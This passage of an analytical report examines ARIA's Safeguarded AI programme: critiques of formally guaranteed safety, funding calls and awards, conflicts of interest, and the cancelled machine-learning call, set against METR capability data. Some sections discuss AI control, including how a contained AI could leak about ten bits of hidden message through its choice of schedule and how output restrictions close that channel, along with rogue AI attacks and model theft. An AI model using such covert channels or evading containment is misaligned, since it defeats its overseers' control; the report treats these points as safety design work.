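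Neither revision changed the foundations of the thesis. Dalrymple kept the three claims to refute, the gatekeeper, the planned demonstration, and the stag hunt with its thresholds of 15 years and 5%. He also ended both versions with the same open questions, including whether the UK could attract a strong enough team for the Machine Learning area. His summaries of the consultation name no experts and list no objections that he rejected, so an outsider cannot tell whether anyone challenged the foundations.

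### Yoshua Bengio as Scientific Director

On 7 August 2024, ARIA announced the programme's best-known adviser in *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director*. Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on deep learning. He was to provide "scientific and strategic advice" across the programme, focusing on the Applications and Machine Learning areas.

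ARIA's announcement gives Bengio no power to approve, veto or redirect anything, although his title sounds senior to Dalrymple's. Under ARIA's rules, the programme director still recommended projects and the chief executive still approved them. Bengio could try to persuade them, and his reputation perhaps gave his advice more weight than an ordinary consultant's, because ARIA would not have wanted him to resign in public.

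He was not a neutral judge either. He had already co-written the position paper on guaranteed safe AI, and ARIA pointed out how closely his research agenda matched the programme. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) says that agenda involves approximate reasoning about probabilities, the kind of method that v1.2 newly allowed. Dalrymple did not attribute the change to him.

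ARIA could have found a more sceptical adviser in Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with roughly a million users. He attended the workshop where researchers drafted the position paper but turned down an offer to be a co-author. He explained in a comment under Ammann's post that he admired the people involved but did not believe their core claims.

### A proof about a model

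Later in August, Dickson (2024) published *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a long case against the approach. He argued first that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has proved how an engineered machine will behave in the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers proved that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

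Hatfield-Dodds (2024) made a similar point that October in a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks a world model only moves the safety problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

Ammann replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. If it says only that a temperature will stay below 50, it can be right without predicting the temperature. Her argument has two steps. Let W be everything that can really happen and M everything that the model allows:

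1. W is contained in M, so the model leaves out nothing that can happen.
2. Everything in M is safe.

If both are true, everything that can really happen is safe, even if M also includes many events that never will.

A proof checker confirms only the second step. The first is a claim about the world, which engineers can support with evidence but cannot prove. They can make it more likely to be true by enlarging M, but this makes the second step harder. For example, if the model allows every power station and battery on a grid to fail at once, no controller can be proved safe. Hatfield-Dodds answered that it was "risible" to expect models that are both broad enough to be safe and narrow enough to be useful. Ammann also relied on a monitor that hands over to a backup controller when incoming data do not fit the model. Hatfield-Dodds thought the monitor was an excellent idea, but pointless for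 anybody who really had a guarantee.

Dickson has a good case against the word "guaranteed", but a weaker one against the engineering. Ammann pointed out that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that hers at least states them openly, so people can challenge them. Dickson also went too far in reading the advocates as promising failure rates of 0%. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a quantitative guarantee, which can be an upper limit on the failure rate that is above zero.

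Dickson raised a further difficulty for Dalrymple's hope that rival countries would check each other's safety certificates. A correct proof might describe a different machine from the one in front of the inspector, who would have to examine the hardware continually to be sure. Ammann suggested cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but she still lists the problem as open in the second thesis.

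### Harm, people and living things

The next objection is that nobody can define harm precisely enough to prove its absence. Dickson's example is misinformation from a chatbot. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, and the developer cannot know who will read an answer or whose mind to model.

Ammann largely conceded this case. She thought natural language was too open-ended for safety to be formally specified, and she did not recommend the approach for chatbots. In narrower settings, she wanted people to specify which states a system must avoid, without trying to capture human preferences as a whole. For a power grid, these might be states where voltage or frequency is outside set limits. AI assistants could search for surprising consequences of a draft specification, and anyone affected could read and dispute it. Dalrymple had made a similar change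 in v1.2, where his example of a condition to define is "injured" instead of "harmed".

A commenter under Ammann's post asked how anyone would specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology, since she had said the approach is meant for systems capable of doing so. Her answer is to contain the system and restrict its outputs. Suppose it plans deliveries and 1,000 schedules would meet the specification. By choosing among them, it could send a hidden message of about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If it must also prove that its schedule is the only acceptable one, it can only give that schedule or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

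Dalrymple took up the same idea in his July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, where he described specifications that use fifty tiebreakers to single out one answer. He estimated that tasks of this kind could eventually make up 5–12% of GDP, which is a lot of work but leaves out about nine-tenths of the economy. Hatfield-Dodds had complained that advocates call rigorous guarantees necessary for current or near-future AI, but use closed, well-understood domains to argue that they are feasible. Dalrymple's estimate roughly indicates how much of the economy those domains might cover.

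Biology is an even harder case. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make dangerous sequences. Dickson replied that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating all 36 trillion cells of a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds thought the proposal required "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

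The defenders offered two ways to avoid the simulation. Ammann proposed comparing each protein that a virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus cannot infect anybody. The test is cautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Omohundro, commenting under her post, said that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences and the machine would provably make only those. He said he had never meant the machine to judge safety itself.

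Omohundro's version is easier to build, but leaves the biological judgement to the board. Ammann's version tests only for entry into cells, which is one route to harm. It would miss another that Dickson had mentioned, sequences inserted directly into human DNA with gene-editing tools.

These objections are only a minor problem for a demonstration on a power grid, because Dalrymple deliberately chose domains that scientists already understand. They matter more for his larger goal of defending humanity against rogue AI, which could attack through biology or by manipulating people.

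### The cost of proof

In 2024, proof search looked like one of the least feasible parts of the plan. Hatfield-Dodds said that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, was far too large for verification tools. After Kolly and Segerie explained the plan, a commenter doubted that its method could produce even a provably safe robot factory.

Ammann mostly agreed about large models. She said the guarantees concern the world model, which might contain some small neural networks. This aim was narrower than the one in the first thesis. There, Dalrymple wanted to turn a frontier model into a verifiable network, for example by removing parts of it or training a smaller copy, and set no limit on the final size.

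The advocates expected AI to do the rest of the work by finding the proofs itself, and progress in mathematics has borne them out. Ammann reported in early 2025 that the best success rate on miniF2F, a standard set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. By late 2026, AI systems were proving conjectures that had been open for decades, in some cases with proofs that a computer could check. The objection that machines cannot find difficult proofs is no longer reasonable.

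The next test is software, where DARPA's HACMS programme used formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, that withstood skilled attackers' attempts to break into real systems such as a helicopter. But the work took a great deal of expert labour, and Ammann notes in the second thesis that the effort has scaled poorly as systems get larger. In its 2026 cybersecurity call, ARIA asks teams to build production-grade components with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints, using AI to produce proofs that would otherwise be infeasible. The call shows what ARIA now believes is feasible, but finished components would be better evidence that it is.

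The amount of software that needs checking is also growing as code becomes easier to write, so making proofs easier to produce helps only if they keep up. The second thesis cites a test in which an AI model rewrote a 16,000-line scientific toolkit on its own, a job that would take a human engineer two to 17 weeks.

Physical systems with neural networks in control are harder, and the mathematics shows why. One kind of certificate in the first thesis, called a barrier certificate, is a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system. In its probabilistic form, it has to meet three conditions:

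- B is never negative;
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state;
- from any state, the average value of B at the next moment is no higher than its value now.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of B at the start. To cap that probability at one in 10,000, B must start at 0.0001 or less. An AI system can train a small neural network to serve as B, and nobody needs to know how the system found it.

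The checker still has to confirm the third condition for every state. If it divides each variable into ten ranges, two variables give 100 cases, while 20 variables give 10²⁰. Researchers try to avoid checking so many cases by breaking the system into parts and proving properties of each, which is easier when the parts affect each other in limited ways. Ammann accepts in the second thesis that it may not be feasible to prove explicitly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and she is counting on learned certificates instead.

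So the objection about cost is now much weaker for mathematics and somewhat weaker for software, but remains serious for physical control. Dickson partly foresaw this. He accepted that AI would probably help prove theorems, and thought the greatest difficulties came earlier, in building the model and writing the specification. In the second thesis, Ammann similarly expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proof search improves.

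### Whether the results would come in time

Dickson also argued that help from AI would come too late. He reasoned that human experts had already spent millions of hours on the underlying sciences, so AI of human ability would not bring a breakthrough. Only superintelligence might bring one, and by then the danger would have arrived. Ammann answered that much weaker systems would be enough. Programming assistants were already useful, and she expected similar assistants for mathematical modelling soon.

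Dickson was too pessimistic about proofs, but it is not yet clear whether the same is true of world models. In November 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Better models make the tools quicker to build, but they also bring forward the date by which the world needs them. In the July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said the funded work was on track to produce usable tools by the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish.

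Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it meant losing his bet. Another commenter thought this unfair, because the position paper was less than a year old and ARIA was already funding projects that would serve as tests. The exchange is quite a good argument for public funding, because a demonstration might settle the disagreement, which more essays would not have done.

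### Four assumptions about the outside world

The programme also rested on assumptions that mathematicians could not check. For each one, the table gives an observation that would have counted decisively against it and compares that observation with what Dalrymple wrote in the first thesis.

| Assumption | What would have refuted it | Did the first thesis name a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI would advance slowly enough for the programme to need its own specialised models | General models learn to write formal models and proofs before the Machine Learning team delivers anything | No |
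| Dangerous models would stay in a few secure hands | A developer releases, or a thief steals, a model that can do grave harm | No |
| Leading states and companies could agree to follow the safe path | A leading power commits itself to racing whatever the safe path offers | Partly: thresholds of 15 years and 5%, but no way to measure what the players believed |
| The UK could host a strong enough Machine Learning team | The call closes without a bidder who meets the criteria | Partly: a list of desirable qualities, but no minimum standard or fallback |

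Dalrymple set a 15-year limit for reaching the final goal but did not forecast what ordinary models would be able to do by the time his team was ready. He later decided that these models would gain many of the necessary skills anyway, and cancelled that area of work.

To control access to the programme's own work, Dalrymple wanted secrecy and a board to review every release from the Machine Learning organisation. But the stag hunt has only two players, and if hundreds of groups can run a dangerous model, an agreement between two of them does not remove the risk. Dalrymple expected some rogue AIs and wanted guaranteed systems to defend against them, but he did not say how many rogue AIs the defence could withstand. A commenter under Ammann's post thought the top laboratories were nowhere near secure enough to stop a determined state from stealing their models.

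Readers questioned the hope of international agreement almost immediately. In February 2024, a commenter on *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* doubted that 5% of the value of unconstrained AI would persuade anyone to give up the rest, and suspected that the plan would need worldwide enforcement. The commenter on Kolly and Segerie similarly doubted that governments would accept the sacrifices safety required. In v1.2, Dalrymple added plans for cooperation between researchers but did not change the thresholds or the reasoning.

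He was most open about the UK team. He wanted a British institution with outside co-funding, excellent cybersecurity, the ability to recruit leading researchers, and a board devoted to the public benefit. Few existing organisations could have offered all of this, and he said he did not yet know whether strong enough people would come.

### What an independent review could have caught

An independent reviewer in 2024 could have caught the weakness in the international plan, since ordinary readers caught it without being paid. A security specialist would probably have asked what happens if dangerous models spread. The risk about the UK team had already been published, so a reviewer would only have needed to ask for a fallback.

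The speed of AI progress was harder to foresee, and Dalrymple, who followed the field closely, underestimated it. Even without a better forecast, a reviewer could have asked what ordinary models would have to do to make the Machine Learning area unnecessary. Dalrymple could then have written a fixed set of modelling and proof tasks, agreed in advance on a score at which the spending would stop, and tested each new frontier model on the tasks.

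A sceptical reviewer with a veto might have done harm as well as good. Gur wanted programmes that divided experts, and Hatfield-Dodds might have voted against this one. But he supported using AI to write formally verified software, and Dickson wanted more work on proving that critical code is free of bugs. The second thesis starts with cybersecurity, so by 2026 the programme had moved close to what its critics thought feasible in 2024. Ammann gives other reasons for the move, mainly the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks.

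If such critics had advised Dalrymple without holding a veto, he could still have made his bet, but he would have had to write down when he would abandon it. Instead, stopping the Machine Learning area depended on him noticing that the reasons for it no longer held and being willing to say so.

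## Writing the funding calls and choosing the teams

Dalrymple turned the first thesis into six calls for proposals, which he published between April 2024 and June 2025. He began with Theory, the part of the Tooling area in which mathematicians define a language for world models, safety specifications and proofs. Dalrymple wrote in that call that most of the thesis depended on whether this work made progress.

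| Part | Call opened | Budget | Teams sought | What applicants had to offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 11 April 2024 | £3.5m, then about £1.9m | 10–16 | A mathematical problem that may be critical to the language, with formal criteria for success |
| Applications | 7 August 2024 | £5.4m, then £8.2m or £8.4m | About 10, then 2–4 | A safety-critical use worth billions of pounds, with an existing method to beat |
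| Sociotechnical work | 15 October 2024 | £3.4m, then £1m | 2–6 | Expertise in economics, law, politics or society, and results that could shape the systems' design and use |
| Platform (backend and interfaces) | 11 February 2025 | £14.2m | 3–6 | A record of building new software, with strong mathematics or interface design |
| Machine Learning, first phase | 2 April 2025 | £1m | Up to 5 | A credible technical team and a plan for the organisation |
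| Machine Learning, second phase | 25 June 2025 | £18m | 1 | Full technical and governance plans, and £3.6m of outside money |

In the first four calls, Dalrymple also used a common set of criteria: what the project would add to the programme as a whole, how it differed from work funded elsewhere, how clear the plan was, how it dealt with ethical and legal risks, how motivated the team was, and how the UK would benefit.

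The budgets of the six calls add up to £45.5m. The later phases that Dalrymple planned for Theory, Applications and sociotechnical work bring the total to between £56.6m and £56.8m, leaving a little over £2m of the £59m budget. The total is a range because Dalrymple gave two different figures for the second Applications phase in the same document. Machine Learning would have taken almost a third of the budget, and Theory about a tenth.

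### What each call asked for

Dalrymple opened the Platform call in February 2025, a month before he planned to decide on a second phase for Theory. He therefore started seeking teams for the expensive work before the cheaper Theory work had fully tested the foundations. The mathematicians were not due to hand over a full definition of their language until September 2026, so software developers would spend their first year working towards a language that had not been fully defined. This was hard to avoid because the programme had to finish in 2027. Dalrymple limited the risk by making every Platform team pass a review after 12 months. Backend teams would have to show by then that they had worked out in detail what the mathematicians needed.

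Dalrymple wanted each theory applicant to pick one part of the problem, compare two or three ways of tackling it, and define success precisely enough for a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. Applicants also had to explain how the project differed from what they would do without ARIA's money. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme TA1.1 Call* (2024) gave them four pages for all this. At the end, one lead author would combine the results into a dissertation-length reference document.

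The Applications call was open to developers who wanted to build a product and to organisations that might use one. Dalrymple had planned to publish it in May 2024 but published it in August. His list of possible uses included railway signals, mobile networks and the bioreactors that produce vaccines. In the first phase, teams would write models of their field by hand and set a series of test problems, from simple to complex, which the other areas would use as benchmarks.

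The programme director steered applicants away from verified software, although he thought it highly suitable for his method. ARIA exists to change people's minds about what is possible, and he believed AI researchers already considered verified software possible and valuable. ARIA took the opposite view in its 2026 cybersecurity call.

Dalrymple wanted the sociotechnical work to produce, among other things, ways for the public to draw F–N curves, which show how often society would tolerate accidents that kill N or more people. These curves are common in nuclear energy and aviation. An F–N curve would fill a gap in the first thesis's example of a specification for harm, which treats one injury and a million injuries alike.

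Dalrymple funded six teams, the most the call allowed. Markus Brill at Warwick studies how to combine people's differing preferences about safety, and Cullen O'Keefe at the Institute for Law & AI works on AI systems that follow the law. Alex Petropoulos at the Centre for Future Generations designs governance models for organisations that do advanced AI research. The Machine Learning organisation, which was never created, would have been the most obvious user of his work within the programme.

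That organisation was to receive the programme's largest award. Dalrymple wanted a single British non-profit to do all the work under tight security. Companies and universities could not hold the award, but they could set up an affiliated non-profit with its own board. In the first phase, up to five teams would each get funding for one or two people to spend three and a half months writing a full proposal. They could discuss their ideas with Dalrymple and Bengio in at least two 90-minute meetings. Teams without this funding could also compete for the £18m.

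In the second phase, Dalrymple allowed applicants up to 40 pages on how they would run the organisation and up to 10 on their technical plan. He also required at least £3.6m in pledges from other funders, an exception to ARIA's usual terms.

Two of Dalrymple's technical questions came close to the test that the first thesis had lacked. Applicants had to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already performed on each of the four technical objectives, then forecast how the results would change over two years, both through their own work and through general progress in AI. A careful answer could have shown how much of the improvement would come without ARIA. Dalrymple warned that he might fund nobody, but he did not say how good ordinary tools would have to become for him to withhold the award. He eventually cancelled the area without making an award.

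### What ARIA signed in summer 2025

ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) includes nine Safeguarded AI awards that the agency signed between July and September 2025, worth £14.8m in total. ARIA does not say which call each award came from, but five contracts match the Platform call in size and, in four cases, exact length:

- Obsidian Systems, £4.0m;
- Ink & Switch, £3.2m;
- Hash, £3.0m;
- Topos Research UK, £1.4m;
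- Topos Institute, £1.1m.

They total £12.8m, a little under the £14.2m budget. The Manufacturing Technology Centre and the company Recursive Safeguarding each won a three-month award of about £100,000, which fits the first phase of Machine Learning.

### Who reviewed proposals and who decided

The chief executive had the final say under ARIA's general selection rules. Dalrymple shortened the process for the Theory call by skipping concept papers and asking only for full proposals, as he confirmed to a puzzled applicant. He could interview shortlisted applicants before making his final choice.

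ARIA wrote a separate version of the rules for Machine Learning. In the first phase, Dalrymple and a technical colleague read each proposal independently, and if both thought it too weak, they could reject it before any outside expert saw it. The remaining proposals went to at least three other experts, the usual minimum.

The £18m award had a lower minimum of two other reviewers. ARIA added some safeguards at this stage by having reviewers interview the shortlisted teams alongside Dalrymple and allowing outside reviewers to attend the meeting at which he defended his choice. But ARIA asked its reviewers to assess only the technical parts of a proposal, although up to four-fifths of each application would be about the organisation. They would discuss governance at a meeting with Dalrymple but would not have to score it. Given the size of the award and the importance of governance to it, ARIA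 probably needed reviewers who specialised in governance.

ARIA does not appear to have published the reviewers' names, their scores or the number of applicants for any of these calls. ARIA's *Reporting and policies* states that the agency is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders cannot use the Act to request this information. They therefore cannot tell how often Dalrymple overruled his reviewers.

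### What the Theory projects work on

Dalrymple expected to make 10 to 16 Theory awards and made 22. If the budget stayed at £3.5m, the average award was about £160,000. Sixteen awards went to projects at universities, four to projects at small companies and research organisations, and two to independent researchers.

The table groups the projects by main method, inferred mostly from their titles. Several would fit in more than one row. The last column shows how many projects ARIA has marked as closed.

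| Main method | Projects | Examples | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category theory and string diagrams | 9 | David Jaz Myers (Topos Research UK), Sam Staton (Oxford) | 2 |
| Models of concurrent and distributed systems | 4 | Alex Kavvos (Bristol), Nobuko Yoshida (Oxford) | 2 |
| Logic, types and programming languages | 3 | Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey (Southampton, Heriot-Watt and Strathclyde) | 1 |
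| Probabilistic modelling and verification | 2 | Alessandro Abate (Oxford), Radu Calinescu (York) | 0 |
| Supermartingale and neural certificates | 1 | Mirco Giacobbe (Birmingham) | 0 |
| Verification of neural networks | 1 | Stefano Gogioso (Hashberg) | 1 |
| Learning theory | 1 | Vanessa Kosoy (ALTER) | 1 |
| Computational mechanics | 1 | Fernando Rosas (Sussex) | 0 |

Category theory is a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine. String diagrams are drawings of boxes joined by wires, with rules exact enough to calculate with. They suit a programme that has to connect models from different fields, because each model can be a box and the wires show what passes between them. Giacobbe's supermartingales work like the function in a barrier certificate.

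The large share of category theory among the funded projects follows from the call. Dalrymple listed 11 themes that he welcomed, and at least six of them belong to category theory or build on it. The others included Petri nets, a way of drawing processes that run side by side, and temporal logic, which deals with statements about what happens over time. The 22 projects he funded include titles on string diagrams, Petri nets, temporal logic and double categories, which all closely match his themes.

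He tried to keep the call open. He wrote that the themes were meant to encourage specialists without discouraging others, that he would seriously consider other approaches to similar problems, and that applicants did not need to know every concept he mentioned. He also invited people who make mathematics videos and tutorials to apply, although none of the 22 titles obviously refers to a project of that kind. But he was unlikely to fund approaches that conflicted with a probabilistic or causal view of modelling, and anyone who could not state a problem in formal mathematics had little chance.

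Kosoy's project, *Learning-Theoretic AI Safety*, is the clearest exception to the listed themes. Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a system can learn from limited experience. Kosoy uses it to ask what can be guaranteed about an agent that is still learning about its surroundings, whereas Dalrymple's method starts from a model that people have written down and checked. But her earlier work, much like Dalrymple's, represents uncertainty with sets of probability distributions. Rosas, whose background is in complex systems, looks for simpler descriptions of a system at larger scales. That work is also some way from the listed themes, but Dalrymple had asked for methods of simplifying models safely.

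The call was open to different kinds of mathematics, but not to researchers who thought safety should come from something other than formal models. Dalrymple was more explicit in the Platform call, where he ruled out approaches to AI safety without "formal quantitative guarantees".

In the same summer, ARIA also signed ten smaller awards outside the programme, in the wider opportunity space. They were worth £2.9m in total, a modest hedge compared with the programme's £59m. The largest, just under £500,000, went to Redwood Research, a Californian organisation known for studying how to use AI systems safely even if those systems are trying to cause harm.

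### The seven closed projects

In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still marked projects as "active" or "closed" without explaining the terms. Under the original plan, the first phase of Theory would end in September 2025, and teams would have to submit new proposals for a share of the £1.9m second phase. A closed project might therefore have finished on time and not continued, or ARIA might have stopped it early. ARIA has not published why any of the seven closed projects ended.

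ARIA's payment records show that in August 2025 it was still paying the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, which hosts a closed project on categorical programming. This suggests, though only weakly, that the project ran for most of its planned term.

Fewer projects in the second phase would also fit the plan. Dalrymple wanted to explore many ideas at first and then concentrate on a single solution, for which he had budgeted a little over half as much money. Two of the nine category theory projects have closed, compared with five of the other 13. The programme may have narrowed towards its core, but the numbers are too small to show it.

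### A shared language and a small field

Dalrymple chose related projects because he wanted to bring research groups together until they could agree on one language. Researchers who model epidemics, computer networks and power grids tend to use different mathematics and often don't know each other's concepts. He considered this fragmentation part of the problem. Theory teams met every quarter to look for ways to fit their work together, and any change of direction had to go through Dalrymple and usually the other teams.

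He also planned to judge the teams partly on how useful they were to each other. Twice a year, Creators would report in a confidential survey whether they were using each other's results and how well their colleagues collaborated. He aimed to estimate each team's Shapley value, a game-theory measure for dividing credit for joint work. A member's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins the group, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. For example, if a language and a proof checker are worth nothing separately and £10m together, each gets £5m of the credit.

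This gives mathematicians a reason to produce work that others can build on, which an ordinary grant seldom does. It also puts dissenters at a disadvantage, because a researcher who believes the shared language is a mistake may do excellent work that no colleague has a use for, and would score badly. A survey of people who all depend on the same plan is also unlikely to reveal that the plan is wrong.

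The pool also looks small because some people and organisations appear more than once. Giacobbe leads a Theory project and is part of a sociotechnical team. Topos Research UK hosts a Theory project and apparently won a Platform contract, so it helps both define and implement the language. This could prevent a lot of misunderstanding between mathematicians and programmers, but it also gives Topos a stake in having its own mathematics chosen.

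### Conflicts of interest

ARIA's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2024) applies to everyone who works with the agency. A conflict exists when a secondary interest, financial or not, could affect someone's judgement, or when an outsider could reasonably think it might. The policy also covers partners, parents, children, siblings and anyone else whose relationship to a staff member might make fair decisions difficult.

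Staff must declare such interests on their first day and whenever new ones arise. ARIA then either decides in writing that there is no conflict or proposes a plan for managing it. The staff member might withdraw from a decision, or a colleague without a conflict might follow the decision to confirm that it was made properly. If ARIA and the staff member cannot agree on a plan, ARIA settles it in consultation with the chief executive or a non-executive member.

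In ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023), Dalrymple declared consultancies with Protocol Labs and Survival and Flourishing .Com, two fellowships, and unpaid advisory roles at four organisations, including the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. None of these organisations hosts a Theory or sociotechnical project. ARIA's staff also disclose their shareholdings, expired interests and the interests of people connected to them, but ARIA does not publish these.

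Academic ties are harder to trace because the register does not cover co-authors. Abate, who leads one of Oxford's three Theory projects, co-wrote the position paper on guaranteed safe AI with Dalrymple, and it appeared in May 2024 while the Theory call was open. Dalrymple had also come to ARIA from Oxford. Neither fact shows favouritism, since Abate is an established expert in verifying systems that behave unpredictably, and most qualified people in such a small field know each other. But if an outsider could reasonably see the co-authorship as a conflict, as seems likely, ARIA's selection rules would have required Dalrymple to withdraw from judging the proposal. ARIA does not appear to publish withdrawals, so outsiders cannot check whether he did.

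The rules also do not limit a director's preference for people who share his ideas. Dalrymple's job was to choose researchers who could advance his approach. That left the reviewers or the chief executive to question whether the chosen teams were too similar.

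## Stopping or redirecting work: the cancelled machine-learning call

Dalrymple opened the £18m call for a Machine Learning organisation in June 2025, but within a few months he no longer expected to make the award. In an interview ARIA published on 28 November, he said he had told Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and Antony Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would more likely than not select no team. Rowstron replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that they could abandon the selection so close to the deadline. He quickly agreed, and Gur then approved the cancellation on a call.

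ARIA has not said when this happened. Dalrymple had set an application deadline of 1 October 2025. Unless ARIA extended it, the conversation probably took place in September, about two months before the announcement, and Dalrymple decided before he could read the finished bids. He described no written assessment or outside review, and did not say whether he had consulted Bengio, whose advisory role covered this area in particular.

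### What METR measures

Dalrymple cited measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, as evidence that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He relied on the trend across four or five models rather than any single result.

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified notation is:

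P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person.

A 50% success rate would be unacceptable in a power grid controller but can be good enough for finding proofs, because a checker rejects the failures and the AI system can try again. But on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated attempts could raise its success rate to about two-thirds at most.

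### The figures in 2025 and now

The table gives METR's first estimates for some of the leading models of 2025 and the revised estimates it published in January 2026, after enlarging its task set from 170 to 228 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Model | METR added it | First estimate of horizon | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 April 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
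| Grok 4 | 20 July 2025 | 109 minutes | None |
| GPT-5 | 6 August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2025 | 122 minutes | None |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 173 minutes | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

If Dalrymple decided in September, the highest horizon figure he had was GPT-5's 138 minutes. In March 2025 METR had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February to about 100 minutes by August. GPT-5 exceeded that, but its confidence interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes, so that result alone was not enough to conclude that progress had sped up. Dalrymple was right to look at several models together. For models released since the start of 2024, the first set of tasks gives a doubling time of 109 days, or about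 three and a half months.

The January revision cut that doubling time to 89 days, which strengthened his case. But the figures for long tasks are uncertain. The new set had 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found another problem, which is that AI systems find a 30-minute task hardly more difficult than a two-minute one. A model that goes from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than a model that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both improvements are tenfold. The doubling time since 2024 may exaggerate the pace of progress, because GPT-4o, a leading model of that year, had a horizon of only about nine minutes. But every model in the table was already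 past the range where gains come easily, so the gains that impressed Dalrymple in 2025 were substantial.

In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it later added longer and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 138 minutes, it would have reached only about ten hours by November 2026.

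AI may also be speeding up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

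### Whether the evidence fitted the decision

Dalrymple was right about the speed of AI progress, but METR's tasks resemble only part of what the Machine Learning organisation was meant to do. The organisation would have needed AI systems that could draft world models, help people state what counts as harm, and search for proofs. METR's tasks in 2025 were self-contained, and a computer could score the results. Proof search is similar, and AI systems have since become very good at it.

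Writing a safety specification is different from writing a proof, because somebody has to decide in advance what counts as success. According to Newsroom America, METR's latest tests included a similar task, in which AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the case for leaving the work to AI companies was strong for proofs but weaker for specifications. The Tooling area still pays teams to develop ways for people and AI to write and audit specifications together.

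Dalrymple cancelled the call before he could receive better evidence from the applicants' tests of off-the-shelf tools, which would have directly measured how much of the work ordinary models could already do. Reading the results would have taken a few weeks. The applicants' forecasts would have been less useful, since anyone bidding for £18m has an interest in predicting that the work will still be needed.

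### Three reasons for three changes

The cancellation was the first of three changes to the programme. Over about six months, ARIA gave a different reason for each change, and each reason contradicts a different assumption in the first thesis.

| Change | Reason | Assumption it contradicts | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA cancels the Machine Learning area | Frontier models will soon gain many of the needed skills anyway | Frontier AI would advance slowly enough for the programme to need its own specialised models | November 2025 |
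| ARIA drops the second Applications phase and turns to cybersecurity | Dangerous AI has become openly available | Dangerous models would stay in a few secure hands | Early 2026 |
| Ammann makes the resilience of society the main goal | Timely agreement on the gatekeeper has become less likely | Leading states and companies could agree to follow the safe path | May 2026 |

Only the first reason explains why ARIA stopped the Machine Learning call. If general AI models learn to write formal models and proofs unaided, a public funder adds little by paying a separate team to teach them. ARIA could keep its goal of safe AI through proof, and it said its conviction in that vision had not changed.

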